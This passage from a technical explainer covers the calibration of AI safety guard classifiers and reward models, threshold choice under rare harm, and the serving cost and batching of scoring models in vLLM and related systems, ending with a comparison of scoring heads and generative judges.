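| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 22.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | – | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 |

Part of the problem is that the best temperature differs between datasets, and Liu and colleagues got better results when they fitted it on data similar to the test set. But even on XSTest itself, the temperature lowered Llama Guard 3's ECE only from 13.9% to 11.5%, so uniform overconfidence can't be the main cause of its errors there.

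Calibration was worse on jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past safety measures. All six guards that can check prompts had a higher ECE on these prompts than on the answers to them. Llama Guard 3's ECE was 46.2% on the prompts and 20.8% on the answers. The figures Liu and colleagues report for WildGuard on the jailbreak prompts, an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%, look doubtful. With an F1 that high, at most 13.4% of the verdicts can be wrong, so overconfidence could account for at most 13.4 points of the ECE. The rest would have to be underconfidence, which is hard to reconcile with WildGuard's usual confidence of over 90%.

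Calibration also depended on which chatbot had written the answer. Llama Guard 2 had an ECE of 5.8% on answers from Qwen and 39.4% on answers from Zephyr. That gap is too large to be chance, but differences of several points could be, because there were only 33 to 69 answers per chatbot.

More recently, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing guards with their own LLaDA-Guard in *Safety Reconstructed*. LLaDA-Guard, which isn't a decoder, hides parts of the text, reconstructs them once under the label "safe" and once under "unsafe", and checks which label makes the actual words more likely. The table shows some of the results. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, measures ranking on six datasets. The other columns are averages over these six and a seventh set of harmless prompts.

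| Guard | AUPRC (%) | ECE (%) | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1 | 13.8 | 0.48 |
| WildGuard 7B | 92.7 | 10.9 | 0.48 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 92.7 | 8.8 | 0.33 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 90.6 | 11.8 | 0.35 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 87.3 | 9.5 | 0.47 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 84.1 | 12.7 | 1.69 |

Qwen3Guard is the best of these six guards at ranking but the worst calibrated. Llama Guard 4 has a log loss of 1.69, which is worse than the 0.69 a guard would get by always answering 0.5. Its ECE is unremarkable, so the high log loss probably comes from a small number of wrong verdicts with near-total confidence. LLaDA-Guard has the lowest ECE, but Lek and colleagues compared only its accuracy and ranking with those of a version that predicts the verdict directly. The better calibration may therefore come from the base model and not from the method.

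Calibration also varies widely between datasets. Llama Guard 3's ECE was 2.5% on answers to XSTest prompts and 26.6% on BeaverTails, a set of labelled chatbot answers. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that extra training cut the ECE of Llama Guard models by 35–40%, but it was still 23% or more on BeaverTails. The error there is probably high because the dataset's labellers followed a different policy from Meta's. Measurements on the same dataset can also differ. On ToxicChat, Liu and colleagues found an ECE of 14.5% for Llama Guard 3, while Lek and colleagues found 7.7%, perhaps because they used different bins or dataset versions.

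ResponseGuard did much better on its own test suite, with an ECE of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. Good calibration is therefore possible on familiar kinds of text. On unfamiliar kinds, adding a second model doesn't fix poor calibration either. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trains separate models to predict whether a guard's verdict is right, and the best of them had an ECE of 20.6% on 13 datasets kept out of training.

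### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a text is harmful with probability q. Letting it through costs q × C_miss on average, and blocking it costs (1 − q) × C_alarm. Blocking is cheaper when

q > C_alarm / (C_alarm + C_miss)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.05. The guard in the invented example would then let through the 500 texts it scores at 0.02, of which 50 are harmful. Those misses are as bad as 50 × 19 = 950 false alarms, while blocking all 500 texts would cause only 450. After temperature scaling, these texts score 0.125, so the guard blocks them at the same threshold, which is the better decision.

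The operator also needs to apply the threshold to the score for the harmful label. In the forum thread that ctdfuji started about Llama Guard's scores, one user's code prints the probability of the most likely token. For a harmless answer about Linux, that token is "safe" and its probability is 0.9998. Code that compared this number with a threshold for harm would block the answer.

When harmful texts are rare, most of the texts that even an accurate guard flags are harmless. Suppose 1 in 1,000 texts is harmful, and a guard detects 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 texts, it flags 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so about 9% of its 1,094 flags are correct. On a test set with 10% harmful texts, 91% of the same guard's flags would be correct. For half the flags to be correct when 1 in 1,000 texts is harmful, the false alarm rate would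 have to fall to about 0.1%.

A score that was calibrated on one mix of texts needs correcting for another. If harmful and harmless texts each look the same as before and only their proportions have changed, then

new odds = old odds × (odds of harm in use / odds of harm in the calibration data)

If a guard is calibrated on equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, a score of 0.99 means the odds that a text is harmful are 99 to 1. If only 1 text in 1,000 is harmful, the same score means odds of 99 to 999, or a probability of 9%. Correcting for this means subtracting 6.9 from every logit. Platt scaling can do this because it includes an additive term, whereas temperature scaling only divides the logits by a constant. Most of the mixed datasets that Liu and colleagues used were between 13% and 65% harmful, so their ECE figures don't carry over directly to ordinary traffic, where harmful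 texts are rarer.

Some methods set a threshold without using probabilities. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) sets two such thresholds for each classifier it tests, based on 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts. The first maximises the Youden index, which is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. If 1 text in 1,000 is harmful, this treats a miss as 999 times as bad as a false alarm. The second is the lowest score among the 100 harmful texts, so none of them is missed. A new harmful text of the same kind would have about a 1% chance of scoring lower than all 100, and a deliberately disguised one could have a much higher chance.

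When harm is rare, an operator can also limit false alarms without labels, because a threshold that flags 0.2% of all traffic can't wrongly flag much more than 0.2% of the harmless texts. This works only if the scores are spread out. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* also examined a guard that reasons in writing before its verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were practically 0 or 1. With false alarms limited to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall, because there were almost no intermediate scores for the threshold to separate.

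### Do reward gaps match how often judges agree?

A reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss predicts the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B as σ(r_A − r_B). *RewardUQ* (2026) checks these probabilities as one would check a guard's, by binning them and comparing them with observed preferences.

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, checked the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2, where each prompt has four answers and one is correct. A softmax over the four scores gives the predicted probability that each answer is the best. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. The link was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for maths and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that the link is weaker in maths because a small error can ruin an answer, so there are fewer gradual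 differences in quality for confidence to track.

Some of this link between accuracy and calibration may come from how calibration error is measured. If two models are both 95% confident on average and are right 70% and 85% of the time, their calibration errors will be at least 25 and 10 points, even if neither model's confidence is related to which answers are right. Calibration error also depends on the scale of the scores. ArmoRM's scores for a pair typically differ by 0.1 or less, which gives predictions close to 50%, so it would look underconfident even if it ranked every pair correctly.

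*WildReward* (2026) corrects the scale of the gap with Platt scaling before measuring calibration. On one benchmark, its reward model had an ECE of 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM. These figures describe the confidence after scaling, not the raw gap.

Neither test shows whether a prediction of 0.7 means that 70% of people prefer the answer, because both benchmarks only label one answer in each pair as better. Testing this would require several judgements per pair, and direct evidence seems scarce. Thies and colleagues mention a related project by Halpern and colleagues (2025), which trains a group of reward models to match the spread of annotators' preferences.

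A rough comparison suggests that raw score gaps are often too wide for ordinary pairs. The InstructGPT reward model predicted its labelers' choices correctly 72.4% of the time, so its average confidence should have been about 72%, which corresponds to a gap of about 1. In Nadaf's tests, the Skywork model's average gaps were at least 4.5, which corresponds to 99% confidence. That may be right for his pairs, which had a known better answer, but it would be far too high for pairs on which people often disagree.

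Miscalibration can also distort training. *SWE-RM* (2025) considers reward models that score a coding agent's work with a probability of success. If work that scores 0.9 succeeds only 60% of the time, the agent's reward for that work is 0.3 too high on average. An equal error on every score would cancel out when the training method subtracts a baseline, so the harm comes from errors that differ between scores, which can teach the agent to produce the kind of work the model overrates most.

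### Comparing scores across prompts and models

The Bradley–Terry loss compares only answers to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt doesn't change the loss. Suppose an answer about cooking scores 3 and an answer about law scores 1. Subtracting 5 from the scores of all cooking answers wouldn't change any predicted preference between answers to the same prompt, but the legal answer would now score higher than the cooking answer. In practice the same network scores every prompt, so the constants aren't arbitrary, but nothing in the loss requires them to be equal. A developer who discards all training answers that score below 2 might therefore lose nearly every answer to certain prompts, including good answers.

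*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends an additional calibration layer for anyone who wants to use a reward score as a probability. Such a layer needs labels for single answers, such as "correct" or "incorrect". If it takes only the score as input, it also can't remove the differences between prompts, since it treats every score of 2 alike. Another option is to score a reference answer to the same prompt and use

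σ(r_answer − r_reference)

The constant for the prompt then cancels, and the result estimates how often a judge would prefer the answer to the reference. These estimates are comparable across prompts only if the references are about equally good.

Two reward models differ in scale as well as in zero point. To compare them, a developer can fit a temperature for each on the same labelled pairs, then compare the predicted preferences instead of the scores.

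Guard scores are easier to compare in principle because each text has its own label. But a score of 0.8 under one policy doesn't mean the same as 0.8 under another, and the prompt can influence a score that should depend on the answer. Lek and colleagues paired the same 250 safe answers with safe prompts and with unsafe ones. With unsafe prompts, the share of answers flagged was higher by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 21 for Llama Guard 3 and 13 for Llama Guard 4. The increase was less than one point for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate templates for prompts and answers. Liu and colleagues found a similar effect with blank answers, to which Llama Guard 3 gave an average "safe" probability of 63% when the prompt was safe and 16% when it was unsafe.

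## How are scoring models served in batches?

A server for a scoring model processes each text once and returns a score without generating any text. The GPU's arithmetic speed therefore limits throughput, and one modern GPU can score a million 1,000-token texts with an eight-billion-weight model in about 11 hours. The biggest further savings in computation come from processing shared text only once, such as a prompt with many answers.

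### Why scoring is prefill only

A scoring model passes the hidden states from its last layer to a "pooler", software that selects or averages them, and then stops. Engineers therefore call it a "pooling model", a term that also covers models that turn text into a vector for search.

Scoring models don't generate tokens, so they don't need much of what a normal server provides. AWS's *Pooling models on Trainium*, which explains how to run such models on Amazon's AI chips, lists sampling settings, enforced output formats and speculative decoding (guessing several tokens ahead) as unnecessary. The server also starts faster because it only has to compile programs for reading text.

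The scoring pass uses keys and values because attention at each position draws on those of earlier tokens. After computing the score, the server can delete them unless another text begins the same way. A generator has to keep them until its answer is finished. For Llama 3.1 8B, the keys and values for a text of 100,000 tokens take up about 12 GB.

Memory traffic matters less for scoring than for generating text. The model's weights occupy about 16 GB, and an Nvidia H100 GPU needs about 5 ms to fetch them from its memory. Each token takes about 16 billion operations, or 0.04 ms at 400 trillion operations per second. A GPU that generates one token at a time for one user therefore spends nearly all its time fetching weights. Fetching and arithmetic take equally long when a pass processes about 120 tokens. Scoring a text of 1,000 tokens in one pass takes 40 ms of arithmetic and still only 5 ms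 of fetching.

Batching helps mainly with short texts. For example, a GPU can load the weights once for four chat messages of 30 tokens each and score them all in little more time than one message alone. A single long text can already keep the GPU busy, so adding a second one roughly doubles the time.

Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PrefillOnly*, measured that Llama 3.1 8B on an H100 took 1.5 times as long to handle a request with 2,048 input tokens and 256 output tokens as one with the same input and a single output token. The gap should be far larger when a request has the GPU to itself, because 255 extra passes at 5 ms each would add over a second to a prefill of about 0.08 seconds. The 1.5 ratio probably comes from a server that was generating for many requests at once, so that they shared each fetch of the model's weights.

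### The cost of a million texts

A common rule of thumb is that a forward pass takes two operations per weight per token, one multiplication and one addition. For a million texts of 1,000 tokens and a model with eight billion weights, that gives

10⁶ × 1,000 × 8 × 10⁹ × 2 = 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations

An H100 sustaining 400 trillion operations per second, about 40% of its advertised peak for 16-bit numbers, scores 25 texts per second. It scores a million texts in 40,000 seconds, or about 11 hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per hour, this would cost about $33.

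The estimate counts two groups of weights that add no multiplications, which makes it slightly too high. In Llama 3.1 8B, the table that turns tokens into vectors has about 525 million weights, but looking up a row takes no multiplication. The language-model head has another 525 million, and a scoring model doesn't use it. Counting only the remaining seven billion weights lowers the estimate to just under 10 hours.

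It also leaves out the comparisons between positions in the attention layers. For a text of n tokens, hidden states of length d and L layers, these take roughly

2n²dL operations

In a model with width d = 4,096 and L = 32 layers, the attention operations between tokens add 1.6% to the compute for a text of 1,000 tokens but about 33% for one of 20,000, because the compute they need grows with the square of the text's length.

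Other omissions can matter more. A guard also has to process its policy, and a 500-token policy would increase the computation for each 1,000-token text by half. Padding, splitting text into tokens, loading the model and waiting for requests also take time. A server can realistically sustain 400 trillion operations per second only if it is well tuned and has a steady supply of work.

### From a batch of requests to a list of scores

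The server first puts each conversation into the model's chat template and splits it into tokens. It then has to combine texts of different lengths in one batch. If four texts have 100, 200, 300 and 1,000 tokens, a simple program pads them all to 1,000 and processes 4,000 positions, of which only 1,600 hold real text. Sorting the texts by length before batching avoids most of this waste.

Packing avoids padding. The server lays the four texts end to end in one row of 1,600 tokens and restricts attention so that each token can draw only on earlier tokens of its own text. It then reads each text's score at that text's last token, which puts the readout positions at 99, 299, 599 and 1,599, counting from 0. vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, packs texts this way, so the choice of padding side doesn't matter there.

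A server also limits how many tokens it processes in one step. vLLM sets this limit with `--max-num-batched-tokens`. Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* recommends a higher value for throughput, though it can slow individual responses when the model generates text. Suppose the limit is 8,192 and texts of 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 tokens are waiting. The first step processes the first two texts and 1,192 tokens of the third, and the second step processes the remaining 3,808. Splitting a text this way is called chunked prefill. The server has to store the third text's keys and values between the two steps, and it can score that text only after the second step, which includes the readout position.

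Du and colleagues found that splitting inputs of 20,000 tokens into chunks of 512 reduced throughput by 14%, because attention runs less efficiently on small pieces.

After the last layer, the pooler selects the hidden state at each readout position, and the scoring head turns it into one or more logits. The server may apply a sigmoid or softmax, and it then returns the results in request order. In an example response from vLLM's *Classification Usages*, one request with two short texts uses 20 prompt tokens and 0 completion tokens and returns two class probabilities for each text.

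### Modes for scoring in vLLM

vLLM's *Pooling Models* describes two classification tasks, `classify` for one result per text and `token_classify` for one result per token. Reward models and guards use these general tasks. The table shows the usual choices for decoders.

| Model | Task | Readout | Python call | Web endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard classifier with a scoring head | `classify` | Last token | `LLM.classify` | `/classify` |
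| Reward model, one score per answer | `classify` | Last token | `LLM.encode` | `/pooling` |
| Reranker | `classify` | Last token | `LLM.score` | `/score` or `/rerank` |
| Reward model, one score per token | `token_classify` | Every token | `LLM.encode` | `/pooling` |
| Process reward model | `token_classify` | End of each step | `LLM.encode` | `/pooling` |

A reranker is a classifier that takes a search query and a document and outputs a single score for how well they match. According to vLLM's *Scoring Usages*, the score endpoint supports this use only for classifiers with exactly one output. For process reward models such as Math-Shepherd, the developer specifies the token that marks the end of a step and the vocabulary tokens whose logits represent the labels.

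Code written for older versions of vLLM may need changes. Version 0.21 removed the separate `score` task, and vLLM's *Reward Usages* lists `LLM.reward` for removal in version 0.23. The old reward mode returned untransformed values for every token, while `classify` returns a value for the last token and normally applies an activation function. For a model with a single output, that function is a sigmoid unless the model's settings specify another.

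This default can spoil a reward model's scores. Two answers with scores of 12 and 10 differ by 2, which under the Bradley–Terry model means an 88% chance that a judge prefers the first. After a sigmoid, the scores are 0.999994 and 0.999955, and the difference has almost vanished. The order survives, unless rounding makes the two numbers equal, but a training method that uses the size of the gap would receive nearly nothing. The following code turns the function off:

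```python
from vllm import LLM, PoolingParams

rm = LLM(model="Skywork/Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B", runner="pooling")
texts = [format_chat(p, a) for p, a in pairs]
results = rm.encode(texts, pooling_task="classify",
                    pooling_params=PoolingParams(use_activation=False))
scores = [r.outputs.data.item() for r in results]
```

For guards, vLLM can apply Platt scaling on the server. The operator sets a mean and a spread, and the server computes

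σ((logit − mean) / spread)

Setting the mean to 6.9 and the spread to 1 would apply the earlier correction for traffic in which only 1 text in 1,000 is harmful.

Two settings of the classification endpoint help avoid the template and truncation faults described earlier. By default, the endpoint adds special tokens to plain text but not to chat messages, so plain text that already follows the template needs `add_special_tokens` set to false. If the operator limits the input length, setting `truncation_side` to "left" keeps the end of the answer.

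SGLang, another open-source server, runs reward models in its mode for embedding models. This makes sense because both kinds of model return numbers computed from hidden states. SGLang's *Reward Models* gives a command that uses the flag `--is-embedding` to launch a 72-billion-weight reward model on four GPUs, and it lists Skywork's Llama-based reward model as supported. Support is less complete on other hardware. In August 2026, for example, AWS's version of vLLM for Trainium could produce embeddings but not classification scores.

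### Converting a generative checkpoint

vLLM can load an ordinary text-generating checkpoint as a classifier with the option `--convert classify`. This changes the output stage but trains nothing, so the checkpoint must already contain a useful scoring direction. A fine-tuned reward model has one in its head. A model trained to answer "yes" or "no" has one in its vocabulary, because the difference between the two rows of the language-model head works as a linear scoring head.

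Alibaba's Qwen3-Reranker gives a yes-or-no verdict. The operator names the two tokens in the `classifier_from_token` setting, and vLLM builds the small head from their rows when it loads the model. Another setting, `from_2_way_softmax`, does this for a reranker whose verdict tokens are "0" and "1". The same method should work for Llama Guard with "safe" and "unsafe" if the prompt ends with the line breaks that come before the verdict.

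The original form of Qwen3-Reranker computes 151,669 logits and uses only two. For long texts, this adds little computation. In the 0.6-billion-weight version, computing all the logits at one position takes about 0.3 billion operations, while processing 500 tokens takes more than 400 billion. A comment in vLLM's example code calls the original form extremely inefficient, which overstates the problem for long texts unless the software computes the logits at every position. The more practical benefits of converting the model are that the server can skip sampling and that the converted model works with the scoring endpoints.

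### Does a specialised server make scoring faster?

vLLM became popular for fast text generation, and much of that speed comes from managing many unfinished answers at once. An early version of vLLM's *Pooling Models* explained that support for pooling models was mainly a convenience, since most features applied only to generation. The current documentation still promises no gain over running the model directly in Hugging Face's Transformers library.

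In vLLM, chunked prefill and prefix caching, which reuses stored keys and values for text that requests share, now work with pooling models by default. vLLM may still bring little benefit if all texts are different and a script already sorts them by length. It should help more when lengths are uneven, requests arrive one by one, or texts share long beginnings. No published comparison seems to cover reward models or guards in all these situations, so an operator would have to time both programs on a sample of the real texts.

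### Prefix caching

In a decoder, the keys and values of a prompt don't depend on the answer that follows, so a server can compute them once and reuse them for every answer to that prompt. If eight answers of 200 tokens each share an 800-token prompt, reusing them reduces the number of tokens the server processes from 8 × 1,000 = 8,000 to 800 + 8 × 200 = 2,400.

A guard benefits in the same way if its policy comes first. With a 500-token policy and 200-token conversations, the guard processes only 200 new tokens instead of 700 for each request after the first, as long as the policy stays in the cache. This removes much of the extra computation that an editable policy requires. The new tokens must still attend to the policy, so the saving in time is somewhat smaller than the saving in tokens.

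Caching can reuse shared text only if it is identical from the first token, so a timestamp at the top of the prompt prevents reuse of everything after it. Caching also doesn't help much with Llama Guard's 14 separate category scores, because each category's description comes before the conversation.

With several GPUs, a request should go to one that already holds the relevant prefix. NVIDIA's *Dynamo v1.3.0* includes a router for this purpose, which tracks each worker's workload and cached text. Du and colleagues used a simpler rule, sending all of a user's requests to the same GPU.

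### PrefillOnly

Du and colleagues built PrefillOnly, a modified version of vLLM, for requests that need just one output token. It uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of a separate scoring head, but the computation up to the last hidden state is the same as in a model with a scoring head.

PrefillOnly frees memory so that one GPU can handle longer inputs. Since no generation follows, the server needs only one layer's keys and values at a time. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B, deleting the others as soon as possible increased the maximum input length by a factor of only 1.6, because the feed-forward networks temporarily store 28,672 numbers per token, 14 times as many as one layer's keys and values.

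A decoder's feed-forward networks transform each position separately, so PrefillOnly runs them on one chunk of text at a time but runs attention on the whole text at once. This keeps the temporary data small without the slowdown of ordinary chunked prefill. For a compressed 70-billion-weight model on an 80 GB H100, the longest input was 15,000 tokens with standard vLLM, 25,000 with ordinary chunked prefill, and 97,000 with PrefillOnly.

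PrefillOnly also orders requests by their expected running time. For a scoring request, this time depends almost entirely on the number of input tokens that aren't in the cache (the correlation was 0.987 in one test), whereas the time to generate an answer is hard to predict. Before each request, PrefillOnly recalculates this number for all waiting requests and runs the one with the fewest uncached tokens. A request whose prefix has just entered the cache therefore moves forward in the queue and can use the cached prefix before another request pushes it out. Requests gain priority as they wait, so long ones aren't postponed forever.

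One of the test workloads simulates a social network that scores 50 posts for each of 20 users. A user's browsing history averages 14,000 tokens and a post has 150. Processing each history-post pair from scratch takes 707,500 tokens per user, but a perfect cache would reduce that to 21,500. All the systems in the comparison used prefix caching, but under heavy load the chunked-prefill version lost cache entries before it could reuse them.

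On this workload and a simulated credit check with 40,000 to 60,000 tokens per customer, PrefillOnly handled 1.4 to 4.0 times as many requests per second without longer delays. Under light load, splitting each request across two GPUs was sometimes faster.

These inputs are much longer than most chatbot answers. PrefillOnly addresses a memory shortage that rarely occurs with texts of 1,000 tokens, and running requests one at a time, as it does, would waste capacity on short messages. The results are more relevant to reward models that grade long coding sessions or guards that check whole documents.

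### Several answers in one pass

*You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) places the prompt and all its answers in a single sequence, with a special token between answers. The reward model applies the same small head to the hidden state at the end of each answer. The loss is the one Ziegler and colleagues used for choices among four texts, but here the score of each answer after the first can depend on the answers before it.

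The model grades answers about images and videos, where the shared input is often far longer than the answers. With four answers on an H100, scoring them together was up to 3.9 times as fast for videos and about 2.0 times as fast for images. The number of tokens explains most of this. If the shared input has S tokens and each answer has A, the saving is

N(S + A) / (S + NA)

For four answers, this gives 2.0 when the shared input is twice as long as an answer, and it approaches 4 as the input gets longer.

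But a server with prefix caching would also process S + NA tokens if it scored the answers separately. Yang and colleagues compare their method with a version that processes the image or video again for every answer. A cached version should be nearly as fast as their method and wouldn't require a new kind of reward model.

Better judgement would be the stronger reason to score answers together. When both models were trained from Molmo2-4B on 73,000 examples, the joint model averaged 64.8% on six benchmarks and the model that scored answers separately averaged 54.0%. With Qwen3-VL-4B as the base, the averages were closer, at 65.1% and 63.0%, and the separate-answer model scored higher on three of the six benchmarks. The joint and separate-answer models also used different losses, so the ability to compare answers may not explain the whole difference.

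The joint model scores the first answer without any information from the others, but it can use all of them when scoring the last. Yang and colleagues shuffled the order during training so that the model wouldn't learn to favour a position. An answer's score can still change with its position and the answers scored alongside it, which makes the score unsuitable for a fixed threshold. Averaging over several orders would reduce the effect but use up much of the time saved by joint scoring.

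### Scoring inside a training loop

Open-source reinforcement learning frameworks such as OpenRLHF and veRL can run the reward model within the training job or on a separate server. Running it within the job uses GPU memory that the policy could otherwise use. A separate server needs its own GPUs, which are idle when there is nothing to score.

Suppose each update uses 128 prompts with eight answers each, and every prompt-answer pair has 1,000 tokens. Scoring the 1,024 pairs with an eight-billion-weight model takes about 41 seconds on one GPU or 5 seconds on eight. This delay is usually acceptable because generating the answers takes longer, but it adds up over thousands of updates if the other GPUs have to wait. Scoring each answer as soon as it is finished can hide most of the delay. Prefix caching works well with GRPO because all the answers in a group share a prompt.

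Yang and colleagues tested their joint reward model in such a loop, with 50,000 prompts, four answers per prompt and 500 updates. The trained policy's win rate on WildVision, a test of open-ended questions about images, rose from 54.6% to 60.2%, compared with 55.8% when they trained with the separate-answer reward model. Some of that advantage probably comes from the joint model's accuracy, which was much higher than the separate-answer model's with this base model.

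### Filtering a dataset

A developer who filters training data cares only about total throughput. A delay of hours or even days is fine, so the program can sort all texts by length, fill every step to the limit and stop whenever other work needs the GPUs. The million texts from the earlier estimate would take about an hour and a half on eight GPUs.

Compute becomes a problem when scoring the collections used to train language models from scratch. At the same rate, ten trillion tokens would take about 110,000 GPU-hours. A scorer with 0.6 billion weights would need about a thirteenth of that, so a developer might run a small model on everything and a larger one only on the uncertain cases.

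A scoring server saves computation because it has no output to generate. The discounted batch services that AI companies sell work differently. A customer uploads a file of requests, accepts a wait of up to a day or so, and typically pays about half the normal price. The model still generates its answers token by token, and the customer still pays for each one. The discount reflects the provider's freedom to choose when to run the requests.

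### Checking live traffic

A guard that checks prompts before the chatbot answers adds its delay to every conversation. Operators would usually want to keep that delay to a few tenths of a second at most. In the earlier estimate, the pass takes 40 ms for a 1,000-token text, so the main concern is time in the queue.

If such texts arrive at random and the server handles them one at a time, the average wait is

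wait = 40 ms × u / (2(1 − u))

where u is the share of time the GPU is busy. The wait is 20 ms at half capacity, 80 ms at 80% and 380 ms at 95%. A live guard therefore has to run with spare capacity. At half load, a million checks occupy 22 GPU-hours instead of 11. An operator can use the idle time for offline scoring, since vLLM accepts a priority number with each request and can put live checks first. Long offline texts should still go through in chunks, or a live request may have to wait for one to finish.

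Running scoring models on the same GPUs as the chatbot is riskier. Du and colleagues warn that scoring requests slow down text generation, because each long prefill delays the next token for every user receiving an answer. They recommend separate GPUs for heavy scoring loads.

A streaming guard scores an answer that is still growing, so the server has to keep the guard's keys and values, or whatever other memory the model uses, until the answer ends. Each step adds only one token per conversation, so the time spent fetching weights matters again, and batching many conversations becomes worthwhile because they share each fetch. HaloGuard 2.0, for instance, takes hardly any longer to score one new token in each of 64 answers than in one.

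## How do scoring heads compare with models that write out a judgement?

The best scoring heads are about as good as much larger generative judges at picking the best of several chatbot answers, and they need only one forward pass. Generative judges, which usually write out their reasoning before judging, have an advantage on some problems that take several steps to check. Two experiments that each used one base model for both designs ranked them in opposite orders. In both experiments, the most accurate design was a scoring head that reads the written reasoning before scoring.

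### Arithmetic and tone

A model with a scoring head computes its score in one pass through a fixed number of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B), however hard the question is. A generative judge adds each token it writes to its input, so each pass can build on the results of earlier ones.

Suppose an answer includes the claim that 47 × 83 = 3,901. A judge can write down 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 3 = 141, then add them. A scoring head has to do the calculation within its layers or rely on how plausible the number looks. The difference should be smaller if the answer includes the working, because the network can then check each step at the position where it appears, in the same pass.

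Whether a letter of condolence sounds cold depends on many small cues, which attention can collect in parallel, and there is no intermediate result to write down. Writing out the judgement may even lose information if the judge has to reduce its assessment to a rating such as 7 out of 10.

Results on JudgeBench, which contains pairs of answers to difficult questions, are partly consistent with this. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports the accuracy of OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini at three levels of effort and of its own scoring head with eight billion weights.

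| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.4 | 83.3 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 62.3 | 86.7 | 85.7 | 92.9 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 76.6 | 75.5 | 89.3 | 78.6 |

The first three rows differ only in the amount of reasoning, so they can be compared directly. More effort added 20 points on reasoning and 17 on coding, but only about 4 on knowledge and maths. The small gain in maths is surprising, although o3-mini already did well there at low effort. The coding set seems to have only 42 pairs, so one pair is worth 2.4 points.

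*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests tone with prompts that each call for a particular style. For example, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another for an explanation to teenagers at a community workshop. Each of the 1,097 test items has four answers, only one of which suits a given prompt. On the writing items, the scoring head Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B ranked 67.7% of pairs correctly. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general chat model that rated each answer separately, ranked 33.0% correctly.

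That is worse than guessing, probably because the test counts equal ratings as errors and a judge that writes ratings produces many ties. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 53.1% when it saw all four answers together, and 62.4% in a "verifier" setting that apparently takes the score from token probabilities. So the coarse written rating may explain much of the judge's weakness. The comparison with Skywork is also uneven, because most of the judges in the test are general models that weren't trained for the task.

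### Standings on RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unpublished and from real users. In most categories, a model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. The "ties" category has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Here a model has to score every right answer above every wrong one, without strong preferences among the right ones.

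The table shows five of the leading models in the paper. "Focus" tests whether a model can spot answers that miss the point of the request.

| Model | Design | Average | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Head | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | Judge | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
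| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Head | 78.4 | 79.9 | 50.0 | 77.0 | 94.0 | 96.4 | 72.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Judge | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 12 points higher than the best scoring head in maths but 18 points lower in focus. This is consistent with maths requiring a judge to work something out and focus requiring it to recognise something. All these judges date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

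The standings also can't separate the effect of the design from the effects of the base model and the data. The two Skywork models are the same size and were trained on the same pairs, yet their scores differ by 5.7 points, which is more than the gap between the first Skywork model and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Skywork's results owe a lot to its training data. Liu and colleagues used only the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, but they trained on 26 million pairs selected from more than 40 public sources. Human annotators checked one set of pairs using search engines and other tools. Language models then judged further pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. In a test of individual steps, filtering by language models alone improved the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people improved it by 2.3. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve the score.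 The scoring head outperforms generative judges, but it learned partly from such judges' verdicts, so the two methods are not wholly separate.

Liu and colleagues also report that their models outperform trained generative reward models. This is clearest for the Llama version, which gets 92.8 on RM-Bench, a test of resistance to style bias. The Qwen version gets 82.6, slightly below the 83.9 of RM-R1, a generative reward model with 32 billion weights. Some of the other figures may not be comparable. J1-Llama-8B, a reasoning judge, gets 42.0% on JudgeBench, where guessing should give 50%, possibly because its figure counts a pair of responses only if the verdict is right in both orders.

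### The same base model and data

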